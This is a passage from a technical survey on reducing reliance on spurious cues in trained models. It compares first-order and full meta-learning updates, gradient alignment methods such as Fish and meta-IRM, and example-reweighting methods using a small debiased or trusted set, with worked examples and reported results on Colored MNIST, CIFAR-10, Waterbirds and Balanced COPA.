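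Nichol and colleagues nevertheless argue that first-order methods align gradients. In their analysis, both batches come at random from the same task. Call them 1 and 2, with the inner step on batch 1. The first-order correction is then $H_2 g_1$. Since the numbering of the batches is arbitrary, swapping them leaves the average unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[H_2 g_1] = \mathbb{E}[H_1 g_2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[g_1 \cdot g_2]$$

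On average, the first-order update also raises the inner product, but half as strongly as the full update. Both effects grow in proportion to the number of inner steps, as long as $\alpha$ times that number stays small.

The swap is valid only if the two batches come from the same distribution. In the 2021 procedure, the inner batch is always ordinary and the outer batch always debiased, so the average of $H_v g_t$ need not equal the average of $H_t g_v$. The first-order update therefore keeps only one of the two terms, and the argument that it aligns gradients no longer applies. This is a deduction from the formulas, since Kavumba and colleagues do not analyze the gradients.

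The term that remains can even point the opposite way from the sum. Suppose a model has a single weight $b$, on a cue. The ordinary loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$, which favors using the cue, and the debiased loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$, which favors ignoring it. Both Hessians are 1. At $b = 0.75$ the gradients are $g_t = -0.25$ and $g_v = 0.75$, so the first-order correction is $-0.25$, while the gradient of the inner product is $-0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the three gradients are:

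- 0.75 for plain training on the debiased data
- 0.775 for the first-order update
- about 0.70 for the full update

A larger gradient reduces $b$ more, so the first-order update removes the cue fastest and the full update slowest. The inner product here is $b(b-1)$, which increases as $b$ moves from 0.75 toward 1. At $b = 1$ the model has fully learned the cue, and ordinary training does no further harm because it no longer changes the model. Increasing gradient alignment is therefore not the same as making the model ignore the cue, and dropping half of the correction does not always make the update worse.

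Dropping the term also doesn't change where training can stop, at least in the simplest case, which has one inner step on a fixed ordinary batch and a fixed debiased set. The exact full gradient is then the first-order gradient multiplied by $I - \alpha H_t$, so the two gradients are zero at the same points unless $\alpha$ is large enough to make this matrix singular. In the one-weight model, both updates stop at $b \approx -0.11$, where one ordinary step moves $b$ to exactly zero.

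This equivalence fails when a method has to serve many tasks at once. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) studies many agents that share a starting point and then adapt to their own environments. It finds that the true gradient is generally nonzero and proportional to $\alpha$ at the points where the first-order method converges. The agents' gradients average to zero at these points, but individual gradients need not be zero, so the Hessian terms that the method omits need not cancel. With a single debiased set, random variation between ordinary batches should cause only a weaker form of this problem.

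The path training takes can still affect which solution the model reaches, because a model with 355 million parameters can fit 100 debiased questions in many ways. Once the model fits the ordinary data well, $g_t$ is close to zero and the first-order update is nearly the same as training on the debiased set alone. The full update still contains $-\alpha H_t g_v$, which damps changes in directions where the ordinary loss curves sharply and so partly protects what the model learned from the ordinary data. This protection also fades as the model becomes confident, because the usual classification loss then flattens.

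### Alternating the roles

A first-order method can align gradients from different distributions if each distribution takes both roles in turn. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in an algorithm called Fish. In each round, Fish starts from the current parameters and takes one step on a batch from each domain, in random order. It then moves the current parameters part of the way toward where those steps ended, as Reptile does. Because every order is equally likely, the earlier argument about swapping roles applies here too. Shi and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, subtracting the ordinary gradient from the average update leaves a direction that increases the inner product between gradients from different domains.

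A small artificial dataset illustrates this. One feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. Each domain also has its own feature, which is 97% accurate there but doesn't work in the others. A model trained the ordinary way on two domains scored 97% on them and 57% on a third, the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer. A model trained with Fish scored 93% on all three.

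According to *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020), the method in *Learning to Generalize* also rotates the roles, by picking a domain at random for the outer loss in each iteration.

Doing the same in the 2021 procedure would have a cost. Half of the rounds would take the trial step on debiased data and the outer gradient on ordinary data. Adding one round of each kind gives

$$g_v + g_t - \alpha\,(H_v g_t + H_t g_v)$$

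This contains the whole alignment term, but it also brings $g_t$ into the lasting update, and $g_t$ pushes the model to learn the cue. The fixed roles keep that push out of the lasting update.

It is also uncertain how well first-order alignment works in practice. Shi and colleagues report that the normalized inner product between domains rises under Fish and falls under ordinary training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports the opposite on two image datasets, where the domains' gradients were less correlated under Fish than under ordinary training. The angles between Fish's update and the individual domains' gradients also fluctuated considerably. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) argues that alignment is not enough, and that the loss must also change little when the parameters shift slightly.

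### A test on colored digits

The closest experimental test of these ideas comes from image recognition. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) uses Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. The cue is color, which agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, so it predicts the training labels better than shape does. In the main test environment, color agrees with the label in only 10% of the images.

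Meta-IRM takes an inner step on one environment and computes the outer loss on the other, then swaps the environments and repeats. It uses the full update and adds a penalty on the standard deviation of the outer losses, which pushes the model to do equally well in both environments.

The name refers to invariant risk minimization, which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. IRMv1, the usual practical version, adds a penalty that approximates this condition. Another baseline, V-REx, penalizes differences in loss between environments without nested loops. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

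| Method | Color agrees with label in 90% | Color agrees with label in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.6% | 16.4% |
| IRMv1 | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Meta-IRM without the penalty | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Meta-IRM, first-order | 62.6% | 59.1% |
| Meta-IRM, same environment in both loops | 89.3% | 13.6% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 72.6% | 73.0% |

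The full method comes within three points of a model trained without color, but much of its lead depends on the penalty. With the nested loops alone, meta-IRM falls below two simpler methods, IRMv1 and V-REx, on the reversed colors.

Using the same environment in both loops gives results about as bad as ordinary training. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) works out the case in which both loops use the same data, where the inner product in the expansion becomes the squared length of a single gradient. Raising that quantity doesn't favor shape over color because it involves no comparison between environments, so the benefit has to come from the difference between the two sets of data.

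The first-order result is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the reversed colors fell by eleven points, and its standard deviation between runs rose from 0.9 to 6.3 points. On MiniImagenet, by contrast, Finn and colleagues found that the first-order approximation barely reduced accuracy. The result here does not isolate the effect of the missing term, because meta-IRM uses both environments in both roles. Summed over the two orderings, the first-order corrections contain the whole gradient of the inner product, at half its strength in the full update. Either halving the term was enough to cause the drop, or the inner steps were too long for the approximation to hold. Accuracy also fell by eight points where color agrees with the label in 90% of images, so the first-order model had learned less about shape and was not simply relying more on color.

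Bae and colleagues also tested the method with less data and with a second cue. With half as many images, it still reached 68.3% on the reversed colors, against 58.5% for IRMv1. The second cue was a small patch of noise whose position also predicted the label. When both cues were reversed, IRMv1 dropped to 13.4% and meta-IRM to 54.5%. They describe this as a slight degradation, but meta-IRM had avoided the cues largely by learning very little. It scored only 58.1% even where both cues agreed with the label in 90% of images, and guessing gives 50%.

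### Cues shared by every task

Comparing environments can expose a cue only if its relation to the label differs between them. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) considers meta-learning across tasks that share a misleading cue. In medical scans, for example, visible equipment may reveal which hospital took the image, and this may help predict several diseases. Meta-learning is supposed to pick up what the tasks have in common, which here includes the cue.

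McConnell shows that correct information about a task can then worsen a model's predictions. In the experiment, the label $y$ is 0 or 1, and a nuisance $z$ is correlated with it during training. The model receives two inputs, $b + 3y - z$ with a lot of noise and $b + 3y + z$ with very little, where $b$ is an offset that differs from task to task. Adding the inputs cancels the nuisance, but the second input alone is more precise, which encourages the model to use it as a shortcut. Giving the model $b$ improved its predictions as long as $z$ kept its usual relation to the label, and severely worsened them when that relation changed. McConnell's explanation is that the task information lets the model infer the nuisance more accurately, so the model gives the nuisance more weight.

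The proposed remedy reweights the examples so that the nuisance no longer predicts the label, and penalizes the model's internal representation for containing information about the nuisance. With both changes, knowing $b$ helped in either situation. The remedy requires the nuisance to be recorded in the training data, and the tests used only artificial numbers. The models were neural processes, which adapt to a new task by taking a few examples as input, without any gradient steps. The result supports the general point that meta-learning needs some outside information about what not to learn, which the debiased set provides in the 2021 procedure.

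### From digits to language models

Colored MNIST shows most clearly that the two loops need different data, and this should also hold for text. The first-order update may well hurt performance less on text. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label in both training environments, so each gradient on its own teaches the model to use color, and only the comparison between the gradients (or the penalty) can discourage this. With text, the debiased gradient $g_v$ already works against the shortcut, so the alignment term only adds a correction to it.

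The size of the correction, $\alpha H_t g_v$, depends on the curvature of the loss. With the inner step size of 0.01 that Kavumba and colleagues used, the correction would be a tenth as large as $g_v$ in a direction where the ordinary loss has a second derivative of 10. They do not report any measure of curvature for RoBERTa.

Other differences are less reassuring. Bae and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on up to 25,000 images per environment, whereas Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained model on 450 questions. Text can also contain many cues at once, and meta-IRM did poorly with only two cues.

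Bae and colleagues ran one small test on text, using sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They ended each sentence with an exclamation mark or a period so that the punctuation predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test. Without added label noise, meta-IRM reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for IRMv1, 56.2% for ordinary training and 76.7% for a model trained on the original sentences. When they made a quarter of the labels wrong, meta-IRM and IRMv1 were nearly equal at 62.2% and 62.0%. The model was again a small network with fixed word vectors, and they did not try the first-order version on this task.

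*Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies a first-order method with the same form as Reptile to language models. The method trains a model on a run of batches from one source, keeps only a fraction $\lambda$ of the resulting change, and moves on to the next source. With models of 124 million to 4 billion parameters, keeping part of the change often gave better average performance across sources than keeping all of it, especially after long runs.

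Their expansion contains the same one-sided term as the 2021 procedure: the Hessian for the new source multiplied by the gradient for the previous one. They interpret this term as the effect of starting the new run from a displaced point, not as alignment. They also compare their method with lowering the learning rate by the factor $\lambda$. To second order, both methods scale the term between sources by $\lambda^2$ and differ only in the corrections within each run, which partial retention scales by $\lambda$ and the lower learning rate by $\lambda^2$. The advantage they found over a lower learning rate is therefore not evidence that first-order training aligns gradients between sources. Their experiments also measured forgetting, not reliance on cues.

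*Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the 2021 procedure. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabeled examples people should label next, and it often picks ones that break a cue. Chew and Wang use these examples for the outer loss, after an inner step on the data labeled earlier. In one test, they fine-tuned BERT to recognize toxic online comments, on data where mentioning an identity group went with toxicity 95% of the time. They started with 4,500 labeled comments and added five batches of 100.

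On comments that break this pattern, a model trained in the ordinary way, with the chosen comments mixed into the rest, reached 39.1% accuracy. Meta-learning with the most successful way of choosing examples reached 63.1%. Chew and Wang explain the gain by gradient alignment and derive the full inner-product term. But their code uses the first-order update and always evaluates the newer batch after a step that includes the older data, so each pair of batches contributes only one of the two terms.

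A simpler possible explanation for the improvement is that the method gives more weight to comments in the small batches. The program adds up one gradient from the original 4,500 comments and one from each batch of 100, all with equal weight, so a comment in a small batch counts 45 times as much as an original one. In the baseline, all comments count equally. Chew and Wang do not report a run with the same weights and no inner step, which would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the inner step. Their method also raised accuracy from 40.1% to 49.2% with randomly chosen new comments. Random comments should follow the cue about as often as the original ones do, so at least part of the improvement does not seem to depend on having cue-breaking examples in the outer loop.

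## Using the debiased set to weight the training examples

In Chew and Wang's experiment, comments from the small batches counted more than the original ones only because of how the program added up gradients. *Example weighting* deliberately gives each training example its own weight in the loss, using the debiased set to determine it. Ideally, examples that teach the model to rely on the cue get low weights, and examples that contradict the cue get high ones.

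Researchers developed the method for other faults in training data, mainly wrong labels and classes with too few examples. They used a small *trusted set* with correct labels and balanced classes in place of the debiased set.

### Choosing weights by their effect on the trusted set

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, state the goal as two nested problems. Let $L_i$ be the loss on training example $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The inner problem is to train the model on the weighted examples:

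$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

The outer problem is to find the weights that give the trained model the lowest average loss $L_v$ on the trusted set:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} L_v(\theta^*(w))$$

The weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong, which tends to make training unstable.

An exact solution would require training the model to completion for every set of weights tried. Ren and colleagues instead compute new weights for each batch, based on how a single gradient step would change the trusted loss:

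1. Draw a batch of training examples and give each a provisional weight $\epsilon_i = 0$.
2. Write the parameters after one weighted step as a function of these weights: $\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of $L_i$ at $\theta$.
3. Differentiate the trusted loss at $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ with respect to each $\epsilon_i$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the result is $-\alpha\, g_v \cdot g_i$, where $g_v$ is the gradient of the trusted loss.
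4. Take one gradient step on the weights with step size $\eta$, which gives $u_i = \eta\alpha\, g_v \cdot g_i$.
5. Replace negative values with zero and divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{\max(u_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(u_j, 0)}$$

6. Take the real step from $\theta$ on the weighted loss, then discard the weights.

If no example in the batch has a positive $u_i$, all the weights are zero and the model does not change.

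The weight of an example is therefore proportional to the inner product of its gradient with the trusted gradient if that product is positive, and zero otherwise. The same product appeared in the analysis of the two loops, but here it is computed for each example separately. It is larger the more a step on the example would lower the trusted loss, and negative if the step would raise it. Dividing each weight by the total cancels $\eta$, so there is no additional step size to tune.

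Example weighting makes its lasting updates entirely from training examples and uses the debiased set only to determine how much each one counts. Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning, the 2021 procedure, instead makes its lasting updates entirely from debiased examples.

The program gets all the products at once by differentiating through the trial step, because computing a separate gradient for every example would be slow. This requires a second backward pass that goes through the first. Ren and colleagues estimate that training takes about three times as long as usual.

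### Weights in the two-weight example

The model from the earlier example predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$, where $x_1$ is the real feature and $x_2$ is the cue. Suppose it has learned to predict from the cue alone, so its weights $(a, b)$ are $(0, 1)$. The debiased gradient $(a - 1,\; b)$ is then $(-1, 1)$. The table shows a batch of three training examples, the last of which is mislabeled.

| Input and label | Loss | Gradient | Product with $(-1, 1)$ | Weight in the batch |
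|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, label 1: follows the cue | 0 | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, -1)$, label 1: breaks the cue | 2 | $(-2, 2)$ | 4 | 1 |
| $(1, 1)$, label −1: wrong label | 2 | $(2, 2)$ | 0 | 0 |

The model already predicts the first example correctly, so that example's gradient is zero. The example that breaks the cue gets all the weight. A step of size 0.1 on it moves the model to $(0.2, 0.8)$, and further steps lead to the correct solution $(1, 0)$. In an unweighted batch with nine cue-following examples and one cue-breaking example, the average gradient would be only $(-0.2, 0.2)$, and the same step would reach $(0.02, 0.98)$, so weighting makes the correction ten times as fast.

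The weighting does much less before the model has learned the cue. At $(0, 0)$ the debiased gradient is $(-1, 0)$, and its dot product with the gradient of either kind of correctly labeled example is 1. All ten examples in the nine-to-one batch therefore get equal weight, and the model starts to learn the cue just as it would in ordinary training. For correctly labeled examples in this model, the dot product equals the squared error, so the weights differ only once the model does better on cue-following examples than on the others. By then it has already begun to take the shortcut.

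### When no training example breaks the cue

If every training example follows the cue, all their gradients lie along $(1, 1)$, so every step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the model ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ whatever the weights. The debiased gradient there is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so the model is still wrong on the debiased set. But every training example has zero gradient at that point, so reweighting them can't correct the model. Reweighting only changes the proportions of examples already in the training data, and here none of them go against the cue.

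*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data, an ideal weight for each kind of example is its frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the training data. If a cue is right in 90% of the training examples and 50% of the debiased ones, cue-following examples should get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and cue-breaking examples a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the cue is right in 99% of the training examples, the weight for cue-breaking examples rises to 50, and training depends heavily on a few examples. At 100%, the training data contains no cue-breaking examples, so their weight is undefined.

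Ren and colleagues avoid the dead end by assuming that the training data include the trusted set. They prove that the trusted loss then never rises if the steps are small enough, and that progress stops only where the trusted gradient is zero. The second result depends on the assumption because the trusted gradient is the average of the trusted examples' gradients, so unless it is zero, at least one of those gradients must have a positive dot product with it. But if the trusted examples are the only ones that go against the cue, they end up with most of the weight. The method is then close to plain training on the debiased set but takes three times the compute.

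The two datasets in the 2021 study are less extreme, since "a" in COPA and "not" in Commonsense Explanation often point to a wrong answer. These counterexamples are numerous enough to offset the single words. Reducing the productivity of "not" from 72% to the one in three expected by chance would require giving each question where it points to the right answer about a fifth of the weight of each question where it points to a wrong one. The high scores of the answer-only models on Commonsense Explanation suggest that combinations of cues have fewer counterexamples.

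### Learning a function from loss to weight

The weights in the 2018 method last for one batch. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, replace them with a function that the program keeps and improves throughout training. The function is a small neural network $V$ with 100 hidden units. It takes the current loss on an example as its only input and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The model then trains on the weighted loss

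$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(L_i(\theta);\Theta)\, L_i(\theta)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the parameters of the weighting network. For each batch, the program takes a trial step with the current weights and measures the trusted loss at the end point. It adjusts $\Theta$ to lower that loss, then returns to the starting parameters and takes the real step with the new weights. The adjustment to $\Theta$ works out as

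$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \frac{\alpha\beta}{n} \sum_{j} (g_v \cdot g_j)\, \frac{\partial V(L_j;\Theta)}{\partial \Theta}$$

with $g_v$ measured after the trial step. If examples with a certain loss tend to have gradients that agree with the trusted gradient, the function rises at that loss, and if they tend to disagree, it falls. The inner product again drives the result, but now all examples with the same loss share a weight, and the function builds up evidence over many batches. Shu and colleagues argue that this makes the weights more stable than computing them afresh each time.

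Before Meta-Weight-Net, researchers had to choose the shape of the function that turns an example's loss into its weight, and the right shape depends on what is wrong with the data. When some classes are rare, a high loss often marks an example from a rare class, which should get more weight, but when labels are wrong, it often marks a mislabeled example, which should get less. Meta-Weight-Net learned a rising curve on image data where the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, and a falling curve on data with 40% wrong labels.

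When a dataset contains a cue, the weight should rise with the loss, because a model that relies on the shortcut has a high loss on examples that break the cue. But the model also has a high loss on many mislabeled examples. In the table above, the cue-breaking example and the mislabeled one both have a loss of 2, so any function of the loss must give them the same weight, although their gradients clearly differ. Meta-Weight-Net would therefore have to compromise on a dataset with both cues and labeling errors. *CMW-Net* (2022), a later version that also takes the class into account, would not resolve this, since both kinds of example can occur in every class.

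### Evidence from image classification

Ren and colleagues tested their method on images with wrong labels or unbalanced classes, but did not test it on cues. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after they corrupted labels at a rate of 40%. In the first column, the wrong labels could be any class, and the trusted set had 1,000 images. In the second, all the wrong labels were the same class, and the trusted set had 100 images. The two columns also use different networks.

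| Training | Errors spread over all classes | Errors all toward one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the trusted set | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Random weights do almost as well as learned ones when the errors are scattered. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regularizer, making it harder for the network to overfit. When the errors all go in one direction, random weights score 17 points below learned ones, so the learned weights must be using information from the trusted set. Like these one-directional errors, a shortcut cue is a systematic fault, so the second column is the better guide to shortcuts. In that column, fine-tuning on the trusted images comes within four points of learned weights, and within two if the first stage of training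 stops early.

The trusted set could be very small. In the second setting, accuracy was only about two points lower with 15 trusted images, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement. This is encouraging for a debiased set of 100 questions, although a few photographs may represent ten classes better than 100 questions represent all the cues in a text dataset.

### Three phases of training

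A large model can often fit every training example, which limits what example weights can achieve. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that many weighting schemes may then offer no improvement over ordinary training if every weight settles above zero. The same happens in the two-weight model, where ordinary training also eventually reaches $(1, 0)$ if the training data contain even a few cue-breaking examples. Weighting makes a lasting difference only if the weights of some examples stay at zero or training stops before the model fits every example.

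Zhang and colleagues analyze when weights learned from a trusted set reach zero and stay there. In their version each example keeps its weight from one step to the next, within the range 0 to 1. For examples with wrong labels, they prove that training passes through three phases:

- **Alignment.** Weights rise for correctly labeled examples and fall for mislabeled ones, until they reach 1 and 0.
- **Filtering.** The mislabeled examples stay at zero while the model's error on the trusted set shrinks.
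- **Post-filtering.** The error on the trusted set is now so small that approximation errors swamp the signal, and nothing guarantees that the mislabeled examples stay at zero.

This sequence follows from the update to each weight, which is a product of three terms, summed over the trusted set: the model's error on the training example, its error on the trusted example, and the similarity between the two examples, measured as the inner product of the gradients of the model's outputs. At the start the model outputs zero, so the errors depend only on the labels, and the label of a mislabeled example conflicts with those of the trusted examples it resembles. Late in training the errors on the trusted examples approach zero, so the update shrinks too.

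The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss, two classes and small steps. It also assumes that similarity is positive between any two examples of the same class and negative between any two of different classes. Zhang and colleagues show that somewhat weaker conditions are enough, and check them on handwritten digits.

The theory does not apply to cues, because examples that follow a cue and examples that break it are both correctly labeled. Under the theory's assumptions, both kinds resemble the trusted examples of their class, so all their weights rise to 1 and the method becomes ordinary training. A strong cue would probably also violate the similarity assumption. If the cue in the two-weight model were twice as large, the inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ would belong to the same class but have a similarity of $1 - 4 = -3$.

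The late phase of training may still be a problem in practice, because the trusted gradient vanishes for any method once the model has fitted the trusted examples. In the 2018 method, dividing by the total would then scale tiny, noisy products back up to full-sized weights. The evidence for a late drop in accuracy is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong, and accuracy fell from 85.6% at the best epoch to 74.5% at the last, compared with 78.2% for ordinary training. Ren and colleagues found that their own method kept its accuracy to the end of training, so they did not need to stop early.

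### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

Ivanova and Ablin examine a different difficulty, which they offer as a clue to why practitioners rarely use learned weights. If the inner problem has a single best solution, the exact derivative of the outer loss with respect to $w_i$ is

$$-\, g_i \cdot H^{-1} g_v$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the weighted training loss and all the terms are measured at the fully trained model. The 2018 method leaves out $H^{-1}$ and doesn't wait for the model to finish training. Most practical methods take a similar shortcut and update the weights and the model side by side, because retraining the model for every change of weights costs too much.

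Side-by-side training can concentrate the weight on a few examples if the example weights change much faster than the model. The model then barely changes, so the same few examples keep the best-aligned gradients and gain a larger share of the total weight at every step. If all examples have the same Hessian, the weight typically ends up on a single example. More generally, if the weights converge, the number of examples with nonzero weight is at most the number of parameters. This bound does not limit how many examples can keep weight when training RoBERTa on COPA, because RoBERTa has far more parameters than COPA has training questions. The proofs also require a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have.

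The relative step sizes for the weights and the model mattered greatly in an experiment that trained a linear model to recognize handwritten digits from 8,000 images, 90% of which had wrong labels. Learning worked when the step size for the weights was between 0.1 and 100 times the step size for the model, but training took about a thousand times as long at the low end of that range as at the high end. Above that range, the weights became concentrated on a few images and accuracy fell. Ren and colleagues' method starts the weights from zero for each batch, so this concentration cannot build up over time. The method can still put all of a batch's weight on one example, as it does in the two-weight case.

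### Weighting without a trusted set

Sometimes there is no debiased set, only a large dataset with a suspected cue. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) address this case in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* with a method called MAPLE. They hold out a random part of the same biased data for validation and replace the average loss in the outer problem with a measure sensitive to shortcuts. If the data come from several environments, they can use the IRMv1 or V-REx penalty. Otherwise they can use the average loss on the 20% of validation examples with the highest loss, hoping that these are the ones where the cue predicts the wrong label.

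They tested the second option on two image datasets, scoring each model by its accuracy on the group of images it handles worst. In Waterbirds, the background tends to match the type of bird. In CelebA, people with blond hair tend to be women.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| MAPLE | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO, which needs group labels for the training images | 91.4% | 88.9% |

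Average accuracy was four to seven points lower than with ordinary training. In CelebA, the share of the total weight given to images of blond men rose from less than 1% to about 20%, although the method had no group labels for the training data.

MAPLE replaces the trusted set with other knowledge, either a division into environments or the assumption that examples have high losses because the shortcut cue fails on them. Wrong labels would undermine that assumption, as they do for Meta-Weight-Net. MAPLE also still needs counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for linear models, some weights remove the shortcut, but the proof requires every combination of real feature, cue and label to occur in the data. The method takes a lot of compute because it trains a new model from scratch to completion before every update of the weights, though this avoids the side-by-side training that Ivanova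 and Ablin warn about. Weights learned with one network also worked for a larger one, so a small model could be used to learn them.

### Weighting for language models

Choe and colleagues used their identity-matrix approximation, described earlier, to learn example weights for BERT. Their method, SAMA, also accounts for language models being trained with Adam instead of plain gradient steps. On a news classification task, SAMA used 11.1 gigabytes of memory and processed 135 examples per second. Ordinary fine-tuning used 7.8 gigabytes and processed 169 examples per second, while a method that differentiates through all the inner steps used 22.9 gigabytes and processed 28. They did not have the hardware to test models with more than a billion parameters.

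The training labels in these experiments came from hand-written rules and other automatic sources, so many were wrong. A development set with correct labels served as the trusted set. Weighting raised accuracy on all six datasets, for example from 67.9% to 85.7% on a question classification task and from 85.8% to 89.1% on the news task.

Weighting may not be the main reason for SAMA's gains. Each time SAMA updates the example weights, it also moves the model along the trusted gradient, rescaled for Adam. By the published formula and settings, that move has a length of 1. One Adam step at the paper's learning rate moves BERT's 110 million parameters a distance of at most about 0.1, so the ten ordinary steps between updates cover at most about 1. The model therefore learns directly from the trusted examples, about as fast as from the training data. The experiments don't separate this effect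 from that of weighting, because the ablations vary other parts of the method and the baselines did not train on the trusted examples at all. The distinction matters because later work found that plain fine-tuning on trusted data can beat weighting.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient-based weighting to shortcuts. Its method, SART, gives each training example a score $S$, which rises if the cosine between the example's gradient and the gradient on a validation set falls below 0.3. The score also rises if more than half of the size of the example's gradient comes from the tokens of the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two gradients, so it depends only on their directions. The example's weight is $e^{-3S}$. An example whose gradient is at right angles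 to the validation gradient gets a weight of at most 0.41, whereas the method of Ren and colleagues would give it a weight of zero.

SART then changes the gradients of suspect examples. If the cosine is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient:

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\|g_v\|^2}\, g_v$$

When the cosine is negative, the formula removes the part of the gradient that would raise the validation loss. When the cosine is between 0 and 0.3, it removes the part that would lower the loss. Cao and colleagues report that examples without the shortcut cluster around a cosine of zero, so the formula should apply to most of them too. A plain gradient step on what remains would leave the validation loss unchanged to first order. The actual updates differ somewhat because the optimizer rescales them and the program refreshes the validation gradient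 only every five steps. Even so, the formula does not explain why the model learns the true rule.

On test questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the reported average accuracy rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%. It reached 40.1% with weighting alone and 40.5% with only the gradients changed.

The experiments differ greatly from training a current language model. They use one network with 3.2 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of RoBERTa-large, on three artificial tasks with 2,000 training examples each. In one task, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. Cao and colleagues write that 70% of the training examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. Taken literally, this means that a pair such as 7 and 1 is often wrongly labeled as adding up to at least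 10. The setup would then be closer to the wrong-label problem than to the problem of a shortcut in correctly labeled data.

The comparison also doesn't show where the gain comes from. SART has access to 500 validation examples that all follow the true rule, and no baseline trains on them. Cao and colleagues list "Meta-Reweighting" among the methods that barely improve on ordinary training, but their results table has no figures for it. Their hyperparameter analysis also reports an accuracy of 74.2% for the same settings that produced the 87.9%, and they do not explain the difference.

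## Test results, and the comparison with a larger balanced dataset

The main alternative to correcting a model with a few debiased examples is to balance the whole training set. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, the 2019 study that introduced Balanced COPA, measured how much this helps. It fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on the 500 original COPA questions, on all 1,000 Balanced COPA questions, and on a balanced half-size version with 500 questions. In 2020, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues added results for ALBERT-xxlarge, a stronger relative of BERT, in the paper *Balanced COPA*.

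### Balanced data alone

All the models answered the same 190 easy and 310 hard questions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over three runs with different random seeds, and the spread between runs.

| Model | Training questions | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 500 original | 83.9 ± 4.4 | 71.9 ± 2.5 | 76.5 ± 2.7 |
| BERT-large | 500 balanced | 76.8 ± 1.9 | 72.8 ± 3.1 | 74.3 ± 2.2 |
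| BERT-large | 1,000 balanced | 74.7 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 0.9 | 74.5 ± 0.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 500 original | 91.6 ± 1.1 | 85.3 ± 2.0 | 87.7 ± 0.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 500 balanced | 87.4 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 2.9 | 86.1 ± 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 balanced | 88.9 ± 2.1 | 89.0 ± 0.8 | 89.0 ± 0.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 500 original | 93.9 ± 1.2 | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 92.1 ± 0.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 500 balanced | 86.0 ± 0.8 | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 86.7 ± 0.6 |
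| ALBERT-xxlarge | 1,000 balanced | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 91.9 ± 0.6 | 92.3 ± 0.3 |

With the full balanced set, BERT lost about 17 easy questions and gained about 8 hard ones. A model that merely stops using cues would be expected to show the same pattern. RoBERTa did better, gaining about 11 hard questions and losing about 5 easy ones. ALBERT hardly changed.

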